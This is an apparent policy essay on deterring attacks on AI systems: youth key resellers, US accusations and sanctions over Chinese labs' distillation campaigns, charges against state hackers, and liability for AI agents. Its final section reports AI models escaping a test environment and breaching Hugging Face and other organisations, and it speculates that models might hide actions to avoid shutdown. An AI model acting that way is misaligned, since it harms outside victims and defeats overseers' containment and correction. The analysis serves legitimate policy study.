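Police often try milder measures than prosecution with young offenders, such as visiting them. In 2015, Britain's National Crime Agency arrested six people suspected of using a booter called Lizard Stresser. Officers also visited about 50 addresses of people who had registered with the service but were not thought to have attacked anyone. Police can use a visit to warn a teenager that they have been identified, without giving them a criminal record.

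The timing of a police visit probably matters. After 40 more thefts without an arrest, the new reseller in the earlier example put the risk of being caught at 2%. If a police visit counts as being caught, a visit after the next theft raises that estimate to about 4%. A visit after the reseller's first theft would have raised it from 10% to 18%, adding about four times as much perceived risk.

The Dutch scheme Hack_Right works with young people who have committed their first computer offence. It can combine training in the law and ethics of hacking with supervised work at a technology company, to help them find a legal use for their skills. Jim Schiks and colleagues evaluated how the scheme worked in practice but did not measure its effect on reoffending.

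Studies of other youth crime are more encouraging. In 2010, Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed 29 randomised trials with about 7,300 young people and found that taking them through the formal justice system did not reduce later offending and seemed to increase it. In 2018, David Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of diversion by police and estimated that if 50% of young offenders reoffend after ordinary processing, about 44% would do so after diversion. Diversion also costs less than prosecution.

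Those results come mostly from low-risk young people, and hackers may respond differently. A visit seems well suited to a 16-year-old who has started selling stolen AI keys to classmates. It would be heavy-handed for one who has only jailbroken a chatbot, since that may not be a crime. An officer's advice would probably not persuade an adult who makes a living reselling keys to stop.

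## Naming and sanctioning companies abroad

American prosecutors have little power over AI laboratories in China. Their staff can avoid an American trial by staying home, because Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens. The United States can still accuse a laboratory by name and restrict its access to American technology and money. American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of distillation so often during 2026 that the year is a rough test of whether accusation alone stops developers from doing it.

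### Seven months of accusations

In February OpenAI told members of a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, partly through "new, obfuscated methods" (Defense One, 2026). On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

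The White House followed on 23 April with a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). The memo named no company and imposed no penalty. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it committed the administration to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold the distillers accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about the three laboratories Anthropic had named, and sent Beijing a formal message.

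On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two senators about a larger campaign, claiming that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* gives the dates).

In July, US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. On 22 July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, as Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. Washington also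 threatened sanctions, and by 27 July China's commerce ministry had publicly demanded that the threats stop.

In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a weaker charge than saying the government directed the campaigns. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation but don't instruct companies to distil American models.

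Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) then accused seven Chinese laboratories, including all three from February. The table compares its figures with the earlier ones.

| Company | February count | September count | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
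| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

Some details in these accusations are inconsistent. The three agencies said DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The models it allegedly copied include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't released until August and September 2025. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the copying would have gone on longer than they said.

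The evidence about Fable is also weaker than the White House's confidence suggests. The agencies repeated that Moonshot had taken "significant" data from Fable 5 for Kimi K3, but Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign names only Anthropic's Opus models. None of this clears either company, and Anthropic and the government have each accused both. But errors in an accusation make it easier for the accused to dismiss the rest.

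### Counting Alibaba's exchanges

Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June figure covers the 45 days from 22 April to 5 June. The September figure covers May to July, or 92 days if it includes all three months in full. The June figure already covers the first 36 of those days. The total from late April to the end of July is therefore between 151 million and 180 million exchanges.

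The 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter average 640,000 a day. If Anthropic did not revise that total for its September figure, at least 122 million more exchanges must have come in the 56 days after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Alibaba's daily traffic would then have more than tripled after the period the letter covered. This is plausible because Anthropic put the peak at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

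Anthropic may instead have rechecked its records and linked more of the May traffic to Alibaba. If the 151 million exchanges were spread evenly, they would come to 1.64 million a day, and the June letter would have covered only about 39% of the traffic at the time. Either explanation could be right, and the truth is probably a mixture of both. There is no sign that Alibaba cut back after the letter.

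The account numbers are harder to reconcile. Anthropic counted almost 25,000 accounts in June, but in September it described a first pool of nearly 5,000 and a peak of just over 3,500 in use. It may have grouped the accounts differently. At the peak, each account handled up to about 850 exchanges a day, which is more than the average account in the February campaigns handled in total. At the invented prices in the earlier example, such an account would pay for itself in less than six hours.

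### Whether being named changed anything

All three laboratories that Anthropic named in February appear again in September. Anthropic dated the new traffic it attributed to Moonshot and DeepSeek to the summer, months after it had named them. Unless it has identified the wrong companies, being named didn't make them stop.

It is unclear whether Moonshot and DeepSeek copied more than before. Moonshot's February count is 15% of its September count, and DeepSeek's is about 1%. If their traffic was steady, Anthropic must have missed 85% of Moonshot's and almost all of DeepSeek's in February. This is possible, because Anthropic has since improved its software for detecting extraction and now tries to attribute whole proxy networks to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. Its February report also gave no dates for the campaigns, so nobody can compare daily rates.

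The counts may not measure the same activity. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and saved at least some of the answers for training. If the 23 million exchanges include relayed requests, part of the total is mainly resale of Claude rather than copying. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

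MiniMax seems to have become more careful. According to Anthropic, it set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to itself. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that it exists to collect other people's exchanges with those models. This could be restrictive deterrence, but MiniMax had reason to hide from Anthropic's bans even without a public accusation.

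Safeguards, not public naming, caused the best-documented retreat by an attacker. Zhipu tried to extract cyber abilities from Fable but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which its employees thought had weaker protection. Anthropic later reported that safeguards had sharply reduced extraction, but the report came only weeks after the September accusations, which may also have contributed to the drop.

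Accusation might still work if a penalty followed it. None did in 2026, just as no arrest followed the warning banners in the honeypot trials. Accusation also needs the accused, or someone they depend on, to think the act is shameful. Many Chinese developers evidently don't, since people don't usually publish methods they are ashamed of. One of the papers Reuters found, from November 2024, openly describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University collected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to train an Alibaba model.

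The accused companies may have more to fear from their own customers. One person, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, asked Moonshot's Kimi to analyse surveillance footage from Chengdu, and Moonshot passed the request to Claude. DeepSeek similarly sent Anthropic working credentials for a Russian government database. Customers who learn of this might leave or complain to a regulator in China, and neither would require an American court. It is too early to tell whether any have done so.

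### The penalties available

The Commerce Department often refuses licences to export American goods, software or technology to companies on the Entity List, but Americans can still buy from those companies and use their models.

An asset freeze goes much further. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can block all of a company's property that is in the United States or held by Americans, and Americans who keep dealing with the company risk civil and criminal penalties. According to Just Security, a freeze would probably disrupt payments, hosting and licences. It would also raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download.

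A penalty deters a company more when the company has more to lose. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it sells cloud computing in many countries, so freezing its assets would be extremely expensive for it. A young lab with Chinese investors and customers has fewer assets to freeze. Adding Chinese developers to the Entity List would also hurt them less than it would have a few years ago, because export controls already cover Nvidia's best chips and Anthropic already refuses to sell to companies in China.

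Two of the laboratories in Anthropic's September report were on the Entity List long before it was published. The Commerce Department added SenseTime in 2019, over surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025, over support for China's military. Both allegedly distilled Claude after they were listed. If they did, a company can continue to distil American models while on the list, and the threat of listing can't deter a company that is already on it. These cases don't test whether listing companies for distillation would work, because neither company could have got off the list by leaving Claude alone. If anything, losing access to chips gave them more reason to copy.

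No company seems to have been officially punished for distillation, more than nine months after Anthropic's first accusation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the US government had put no one on the Entity List for distillation as of mid-October. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to list companies, and there is no public sign that it has since done so.

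The US government came close to blacklisting DeepSeek for a different reason, helping China's military and intelligence services, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). The White House held back because it didn't want to inflame tensions around President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

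Two Republican members of Congress, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the House of Representatives in April. It would set a timetable for officials to identify distillers and decide on penalties:

- Within 180 days, the government would determine which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, and which had supplied the false accounts.
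- It would publish an AI Model Extraction Attackers List of those that had attacked in the past year, and could keep the list online for up to five years.
- Within 210 days, a committee of several agencies would vote on whether to add attackers, account suppliers and their majority-owned affiliates to the Entity List.
- The president could freeze the assets of any entity the assessments identified, but wouldn't have to.

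The Act requires a vote on the Entity List only for attacks that the government identifies in its continuing assessments, after the first one is complete. This limit is useful because it gives laboratories a reason to stop attacking. A laboratory that copied Claude in 2026 and then stopped would appear on the attackers list and could face a freeze, but the Act wouldn't require a vote on it.

The bill also covers the account suppliers, which may be a better target than any single laboratory. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, and Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the same accounts. Shutting down one supplier could therefore hurt several copiers. The affiliate rule would cover a shell company like MiniMax's if investigators can prove that MiniMax owns at least half of it.

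IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act 43–0 on 22 April. The committee had first moved most of the work from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the Act would cost about $35 million through 2031 if Congress provides the money. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the Act to a larger House bill.

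The Act's progress then slowed. Just Security had expected that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of that bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee. On 15 November, Hansen was still calling on the government to pass the Act, and nothing suggests it had become law by 5 December.

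Other members of Congress have proposed a milder approach. A bipartisan bill from October would have the standards institute NIST write guidance on resisting distillation and bring companies together to work on cyber defence, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The bill is a form of deterrence by denial, as are all the immediate measures the three security agencies requested from AI companies in September: detecting campaigns, subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, and sharing information.

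IAPS, a think tank that supports the Model Theft Act, found several gaps in it. Federal agencies could still use models from companies the government had identified as attackers. The Act also wouldn't settle whether antitrust law allows AI companies to share information about attackers. IAPS wanted Congress to declare extraction a form of trade secret theft, which would allow sanctions under a 2022 law.

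### Objections to the bill

Most complaints about the Act concern its definition of an attack. The definition covers unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model, if the person gets around access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms that forbid such training. A foreign researcher who uses a genuine account and real name, and breaks only the terms, could therefore count as an attacker.

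The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes critics' argument that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction for sanctions, and would explicitly protect open-source development and safety research.

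Their narrower definition seems better. It would still cover the campaigns Anthropic described, which used thousands of fraudulent accounts, but probably not a university team that collected 5,000 answers openly. The difference also matters outside China, because the Act's "entities of concern" include any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, so a student in Canada or France could qualify. The president probably wouldn't freeze a student's bank account, but a university's lawyers might still tell its researchers to avoid the work.

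The critics also think the Act requires too little evidence before the government puts a company on the attackers list. The government could rely heavily on information from AI companies, which compete with the laboratories they accuse, and it couldn't publish their confidential information without permission. The critics want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, which would also help the government defend a penalty if challenged. In 2021 Xiaomi persuaded an American judge to block its designation as a Chinese military company, and the Pentagon dropped the designation two months later.

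Chinese officials raised a more basic objection at the Chengdu meetings, where they defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI. In a 27 July statement quoted by Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026), China's commerce ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry threatened "necessary measures" against American actions that harm China's interests.

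The ministry is right that distillation has legitimate uses. American laboratories distil their own models, and NSTM-4 recognises such uses. The ministry's comparison with American companies is weaker. Many Chinese developers release their weights under licences that allow others to build on them, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. Someone who distils with permission hasn't done what Anthropic accuses Alibaba of. But this distinction depends on the terms of service, and on stolen keys and false identities where there were any, so it doesn't show that all distillation is theft.

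The two sides also disagree about how much copying matters. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security, which favours sanctions, admits that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. It sees this as a reason to support the Act, which would require assessments to determine that.

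### Why sanctions might work better as a bargaining chip

Just Security argues that the president should be free to decide whether to impose sanctions, because the aim is to change what the laboratories do. The president could withhold sanctions if the laboratories stop copying, close their account networks and make promises that others can check. If a law imposed sanctions automatically, the president could not make that offer.

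Becker's rule supports part of this argument. A company has a financial reason to stop copying if

(p₁ − p₀) × F > G

where G is what it would gain by continuing, F is the cost of sanctions, p₁ is the chance of sanctions if it continues and p₀ is the chance if it stops. As with mistaken punishment, only the difference between the two chances counts. In this invented example, G is $200 million and F is $1 billion.

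| Policy | p₁ | p₀ | Expected penalty avoided by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats that nobody carries out | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| Automatic sanctions for past copying | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Discretion that depends on conduct | 50% | 5% | $450 million |
| Discretion that depends on diplomacy | 10% | 5% | $50 million |

Guaranteed punishment for past copying might deter other companies from starting, but it gives a company that has already copied no reason to stop. Discretion works if companies believe their own behaviour decides the outcome. In the last row, the government often gives up sanctions in exchange for something like a trade concession, so the company's best choice is to keep copying and hope for good relations between Washington and Beijing.

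The evidence from 2026 seems to fit the last row better. The Next Web noted that NSTM-4 came out three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi. The listing of DeepSeek stalled over relations between the two countries, so the company avoided it without having to change its behaviour. A government can have good reasons for putting a summit first, but each time it does, companies learn that the threat of sanctions depends on the diplomatic calendar.

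An agreement would also be hard to police. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. A lab could close its fraudulent accounts as promised and then buy the same material from a reseller. Any agreement would have to cover purchases, and inspectors would need to see where a lab's training data came from, which any company would be reluctant to allow.

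Discretion also limits the damage to bystanders. Entity List designation would force American cloud companies and model platforms to check their customers for links to the listed laboratories, and industry groups have already complained about the cost. By licensing some dealings or giving companies time to wind down contracts, the government could punish a laboratory without cutting off every American business that uses its models.

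### The November rule on overseas computing power

On 16 November the American government announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. They were its harshest measure of the autumn, but they weren't a punishment for copying. A Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November. According to The Business Times, it requires licences to limit Chinese companies' use of large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Renting that power had let them use Nvidia's processors without importing them.

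The rule targets Chinese companies in general, whether or not anyone has accused them of distillation. A developer that never copied anything faces the same restrictions as Alibaba, and Alibaba would still face them if it stopped copying. In the formula, p₁ and p₀ are equal, so the rule can't deter copying by punishment, however much it harms the companies.

The November rule may still make copying less useful, because a laboratory needs computing power to train a model on the answers it has collected. Anthropic argued in February that limiting access to chips would limit distillation too. In the spring, IAPS criticised NSTM-4 for ignoring the risk that copiers would rent American chips abroad. The rule addresses that gap, so it is related to NSTM-4 even though it doesn't punish anyone for distillation.

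Restrictions on computing power could slow developers considerably. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company usually has about six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Z.AI's delayed flagship could slip into 2027. These are forecasts from anonymous sources, but they suggest that restricting computing power threatens some laboratories far more than another public accusation would.

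The government could use this to penalise copying by refusing licences to companies until they stop, but there is no sign that it has tried.

The rule could also make copying more attractive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers short of computing power can pay for one expensive answer from an American model and reuse it many times in training. Such answers are worth more to a laboratory with less computing power, as long as it has enough to train on them.

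## When the threat of punishment fails

A company that expects the same penalty whatever it does has no reason to stop, and a legal threat can fail in several other ways. For it to deter an attacker, seven conditions generally have to hold:

1. The attacker knows that the act is punishable.
2. The attacker expects someone to identify them.
3. A court can reach the attacker, or assets the attacker cares about.
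4. The attacker expects the punishment to come soon.
5. The attack gains less than the penalty costs.
6. No government shields the attacker.
7. The attacker weighs consequences at all.

Bentham thought a heavier penalty could compensate for a later or less certain one, but no penalty is heavy enough to deter someone whom no court can reach or who never thinks ahead. An attacker can also be out of a court's reach without having a government's protection. If the attacker's country simply has no extradition treaty with the prosecuting country, its police might still help by seizing a server, but they won't if their government protects the attacker.

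### Six kinds of attacker

The table applies the conditions to a typical member of each group. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Condition | Teenagers | Criminals in countries that don't extradite | Companies their state tolerates | Intelligence services | Ideological attackers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the act is punishable | Sometimes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Usually | Makes no difference |
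| Expects to be identified | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Often | Varies | Makes no difference |
| Within a court's reach | Yes | Only when travelling | Through foreign assets | Rarely | Usually | Only the deployer |
| Expects punishment soon | No | No | No | No | Varies | No |
| Penalty outweighs gain | Usually | No | Uncertain | No | Not if publicity helps the cause | Nothing to lose |
| No government shield | Yes | Not always | No | No | Usually | Usually |
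| Weighs consequences | Less than adults | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with different values | Not punishment |
| What still has a hold | Early police visits | Seizures and cancelled keys | Safeguards against copying | Stronger security, diplomacy | Stronger security, little publicity | Containment, liability for the deployer |

Police can easily reach most teenagers, and few gain enough from an attack to make up for a criminal record. The threat of punishment fails because teenagers don't think about it or don't believe it. Britain's National Crime Agency reported in 2017 that many young hackers cared more about meeting a challenge and impressing their friends than about money. Delay also weakens the threat. If a teenager cares half as much about an event a year away as about one today, a penalty two years away will matter only a quarter as much as an immediate one, while a police visit next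 week will matter nearly as much as one today. A longer sentence would therefore probably add little deterrence.

Criminals who live in countries that don't extradite fit Becker's rule better than anyone else in the table. They know the law, they want money, and at home their chance of an American prison sentence is close to zero. That chance rises if they move to a country that does extradite. Ireland extradited Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian who worked with the Conti ransomware gang, and he has pleaded guilty in an American court, according to ThaiCERT's *Extradited Ukrainian Man Pleads Guilty to Involvement in Conti Ransomware Attacks* (2026). If the criminals stay at home, the victim can still reduce what the crime earns by cancelling stolen keys and seizing websites.

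An ideological attacker might poison training data or disrupt a chatbot as a protest against AI. Punishment can help such a person by drawing attention to the cause. If the publicity from an arrest and trial is worth M to the attacker, Becker's rule becomes

G > C + p × (F − M)

Suppose prison would be as bad as losing $100,000, but the attacker values the publicity at $150,000. Each extra percentage point of p then makes the attack $500 more attractive. Some evidence that deterrence can backfire comes from a much more violent setting. In 2009 Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte studied six British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland. Only one, a military operation, preceded a significant fall in the risk of new attacks, and on the whole the measures seemed more likely to provoke violence than to deter it. The comparison is loose, because protesters who attack chatbots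 have more in common with other hackers than with armed groups. Still, making the attack fail without publicity seems safer than holding a high-profile trial.

Companies whose governments tolerate their attacks are easier to identify, and they do weigh the consequences. Chinese laboratories nevertheless kept distilling American models after they were accused of it in 2026. No sanctions had followed the accusations. Better safeguards made at least one of the laboratories give up on a target.

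Intelligence officers know that the victim's country may charge them, but hacking foreigners is their job and is usually legal at home. Their government benefits from the attack while they bear any punishment, so a heavier sentence worries them far more than it worries the people who give the orders.

### Charges against people beyond reach

The United States charges foreigners suspected of state-backed hacking and online influence operations, even though few are arrested. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) counted 24 such cases against 93 foreigners up to May 2019. In each case, either prosecutors alleged that a foreign state was behind the operation, or Hinck and Maurer had their own reasons to believe so. Police had arrested only 6% of the accused, or about six people.

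Prosecutors have other reasons to bring these cases. An indictment makes an accusation more credible because prosecutors must persuade a grand jury or judge with evidence, and it gives defenders details of the hackers' methods. *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?* (Hinck and Maurer, 2019) describes a dispute over whether indictments deter anyone. Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams argued that charging Chinese hackers had failed because thefts of trade secrets continued. John Carlin, who oversaw the early cases at the Justice Department, defended charges as one tool among several.

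A case against Iranian hackers is a better test of deterrence than most, because security companies kept watching the group after the charges. In March 2018 the Justice Department charged nine people connected with the Mabna Institute, a company in Tehran (*Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*). Prosecutors said the company had broken into universities for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

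In August 2026 prosecutors charged 17 members of the institute, including the same nine. In their announcement, reproduced in Iran Watch's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026), they accuse the institute of taking over about 8,000 professors' email accounts at 322 universities and stealing more than 31 terabytes of material, some of which its members sold inside Iran. The 2018 charges already covered attacks on companies and government agencies as well as universities, and the new ones add more such attacks and the hack of the television company HBO. The announcement mentions no arrests and includes a reward of up to $10 million for information on where five of the defendants are.

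The group evidently continued after the first charges:

- On 5 April 2018 the security company PhishLabs reported that its attacks on universities had continued "unabated" since the indictment, according to the title listed by Malpedia, a database of hacking groups.
- In August 2018 researchers found a campaign with fake login pages for 76 universities in 14 countries. Secureworks' *Back to School* concluded that the group was possibly behind it.
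- In July and August 2019 the group used at least 20 new web domains to target more than 60 universities. It was still using several domains from before the indictment, as Secureworks' *COBALT DICKENS Goes Back to School Again* reported.
- In October 2020 it launched another campaign (Paganini (2020), in *Iran-linked Silent Librarian APT targets universities again*).

It doesn't seem to have become more careful, either. Earlier emails used shortened links that hid the address of the fake page, but the 2019 emails showed it openly. So for at least two and a half years, the charges produced neither full deterrence nor any obvious restrictive deterrence.

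This conclusion is limited because Secureworks recognised the group by its methods and servers, so its reports can't show whether the nine defendants carried on or other people replaced them. It is also unclear what happened after 2020. Malpedia lists no later report, perhaps because the group stopped, changed its methods or no longer interested researchers. The 2026 charges don't settle this, since they date the university campaign only to "at least December 2017". If the group did stop attacking universities, better security is as good an explanation as the charges. By 2019 some universities had added a second login step specifically because of these attacks.

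### Travel and recruitment

The best argument for charging people who can't be arrested at home is that they can no longer travel abroad safely. The United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries, and a wanted hacker may lose the chance to work, study or take a holiday in any of them. Hinck and Maurer thought this might eventually make it harder for Iran to recruit talented young hackers. None of the Iranians in their cases was a government official. Iran relied on contractors and companies, whose staff presumably have more freedom to turn the work down than soldiers do.

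Alleged hackers can be arrested when they travel abroad, as Xu Zewei was. Prosecutors say he worked for a Shanghai company that hacked on the orders of Chinese intelligence, and that he stole American research on COVID-19. Italian police arrested him in July 2025 while he was on holiday in Milan (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*). Italy extradited him to the United States in April 2026 (Justice Department, *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*). He has pleaded not guilty and says the police have the wrong man.

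The Justice Department made the indictment public only after the arrest, which may be why Xu was willing to go to Italy. If prosecutors publish charges, the accused is likely to stay at home, as Xu's co-defendant, who is still at large, now has good reason to do. Keeping the charges secret may help them catch the accused, but it can't warn anyone in the meantime. Secret charges might still deter more people in the long run, because after Xu's arrest any contractor has to wonder whether a similar indictment is waiting. The charges also have to be ready in time. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the international chemical weapons watchdog, but only expelled them. Hinck and Maurer think one likely reason was that the United States had no sealed charges against the officers yet.

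A government can also compensate its hackers for the risk. In this invented example, a contractor has a 5% chance of being charged over a career. Being stuck at home would be as bad as losing $100,000, an arrest would be as bad as losing another $1 million, and 6% of the people charged get arrested. The expected cost is

0.05 × ($100,000 + 0.06 × $1,000,000) = $8,000

An intelligence service could offset the threat of punishment by paying each recruit $8,000 more, which it could easily afford. That expense might matter to a small company that sells stolen journal articles. The threat would also have more effect on people who hope to move abroad, who may include the most skilled hackers.

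There isn't much evidence on whether criminal charges deter hackers. As Hinck and Maurer point out, nobody has followed up in detail on many of the accused who remain abroad. The 2026 charges name eight more members of the Mabna Institute, but they don't show that it recruited people despite the 2018 indictment, because at least six of the eight allegedly took part in the 2017 HBO hack. The Chinese company Boyusec disbanded a month after prosecutors published charges against three of its employees, but those employees could have gone on hacking for someone else.

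Diplomacy can undo even a successful prosecution. Turkey arrested Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian who had hacked an engineering company in Vermont, and he pleaded guilty in the United States. President Obama then pardoned him during negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. Arrests can also put other people in danger. After Canada arrested an executive of the Chinese company Huawei at America's request, China detained the Canadian Michael Kovrig, apparently in retaliation.

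The charges seem worth bringing against contractors who travel, especially if prosecutors keep them secret at first. They are much less useful against officers who never leave home. Prosecutors can still disrupt the officers' operations. For example, the Justice Department has seized four domains that Iran's intelligence ministry used for hacking and intimidation.

### AI agents as attackers

If someone orders an AI agent to break into a computer, the agent is a tool, and the seven conditions apply to the person who gave the order. In July 2026, however, AI models broke into a company without anyone telling them to attack it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some of their safeguards reduced, and the models got out of a restricted test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They took about 17,000 actions in under two days, according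 to Cohen and colleagues. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no evidence of tampering with the public models.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out.

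An AI agent can't be imprisoned and has no money to lose. OpenAI shut down one of the models, a research prototype, but that was disruption rather than punishment. If other models tried to avoid being shut down, they might hide their actions instead of changing them. Any punishment would also come too late to interrupt an attack that takes two days.

The law isn't ready for an attacker that is itself an AI agent. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent cannot have criminal intent and that the law doesn't treat it as a person. The people around it may also lack intent if they neither ordered nor foresaw the crime. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. Any threat of punishment therefore has to target whoever developed or deployed the agent.

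How well that works depends on what they intended. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) sets out three situations:

- The user tells the agent to hack someone. The user's own intent is enough for a conviction.
- The user gives a vague instruction, and the agent breaks in somewhere to carry it out. The result may depend on whether the user could have foreseen this. A company can't necessarily escape by deliberately avoiding finding out how its agents work, which lawyers call wilful blindness.
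- The agent does something that nobody could reasonably have expected. Criminal intent is then very hard to prove.

The Hugging Face breach probably made it harder for other companies that give a capable agent similar freedom to claim in their defence that a break-in was unimaginable.

Cohen and colleagues' warning about criminal recklessness relies on a provision of the CFAA that covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". The provision still requires someone to have intended the access, and there is no sign that OpenAI's staff intended any access to Hugging Face. The precedents Cohen and colleagues cite involve deliberate acts. Robert Morris released his worm on purpose, and Porsche meant to send the software update that allegedly caused damage. Courts also generally don't count copied data as damage.

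The August 2026 ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent could help prosecutors with part of this. If an agent is only a tool, a court may decide that the person or company using it was the one who accessed the system. The question of intent would remain unresolved.

Krook proposes closing the gap with new laws. Users would be strictly liable (liable without proof of intent) for commonly known risks, and knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards would be a crime. Developers would be strictly liable for serious public harm. California has already moved partly in this direction for civil cases, where defendants generally can't avoid liability solely because the AI acted autonomously.

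Suppose a company's test has a 2% chance of causing a $20 million breach, and better containment would reduce that to 0.5%. Under strict liability, containment cuts the company's expected damages from $400,000 to $100,000, so it should be willing to spend up to $300,000 on containment. If victims must prove intent and can't, the company expects to pay nothing with or without better containment. Strict liability therefore deters carelessness, which is probably the best punishment can do about accidents like the one in July.

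The threat of punishment could also discourage companies from reporting breaches. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed records of its own tests and discovered that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Two of the three hadn't noticed. If only one victim in three notices a breach, a company can expect to save money by keeping quiet unless the penalty for a concealed breach is more than three times the penalty for a reported one. The ratio would have to be higher if victims often notice a breach but can't trace it. A law on AI agents should therefore set much lower penalties for breaches that companies promptly disclose.

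OpenAI was unusually easy to hold responsible because it is rich, based in California and willing to cooperate. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)) and said he believed there was no malicious intent. An anonymous person running a downloaded model abroad would be as hard to find and punish as any other hacker. Against agents run by such people, potential victims have to rely on denial, for example by giving each account as little access as possible.

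### How states deter one another

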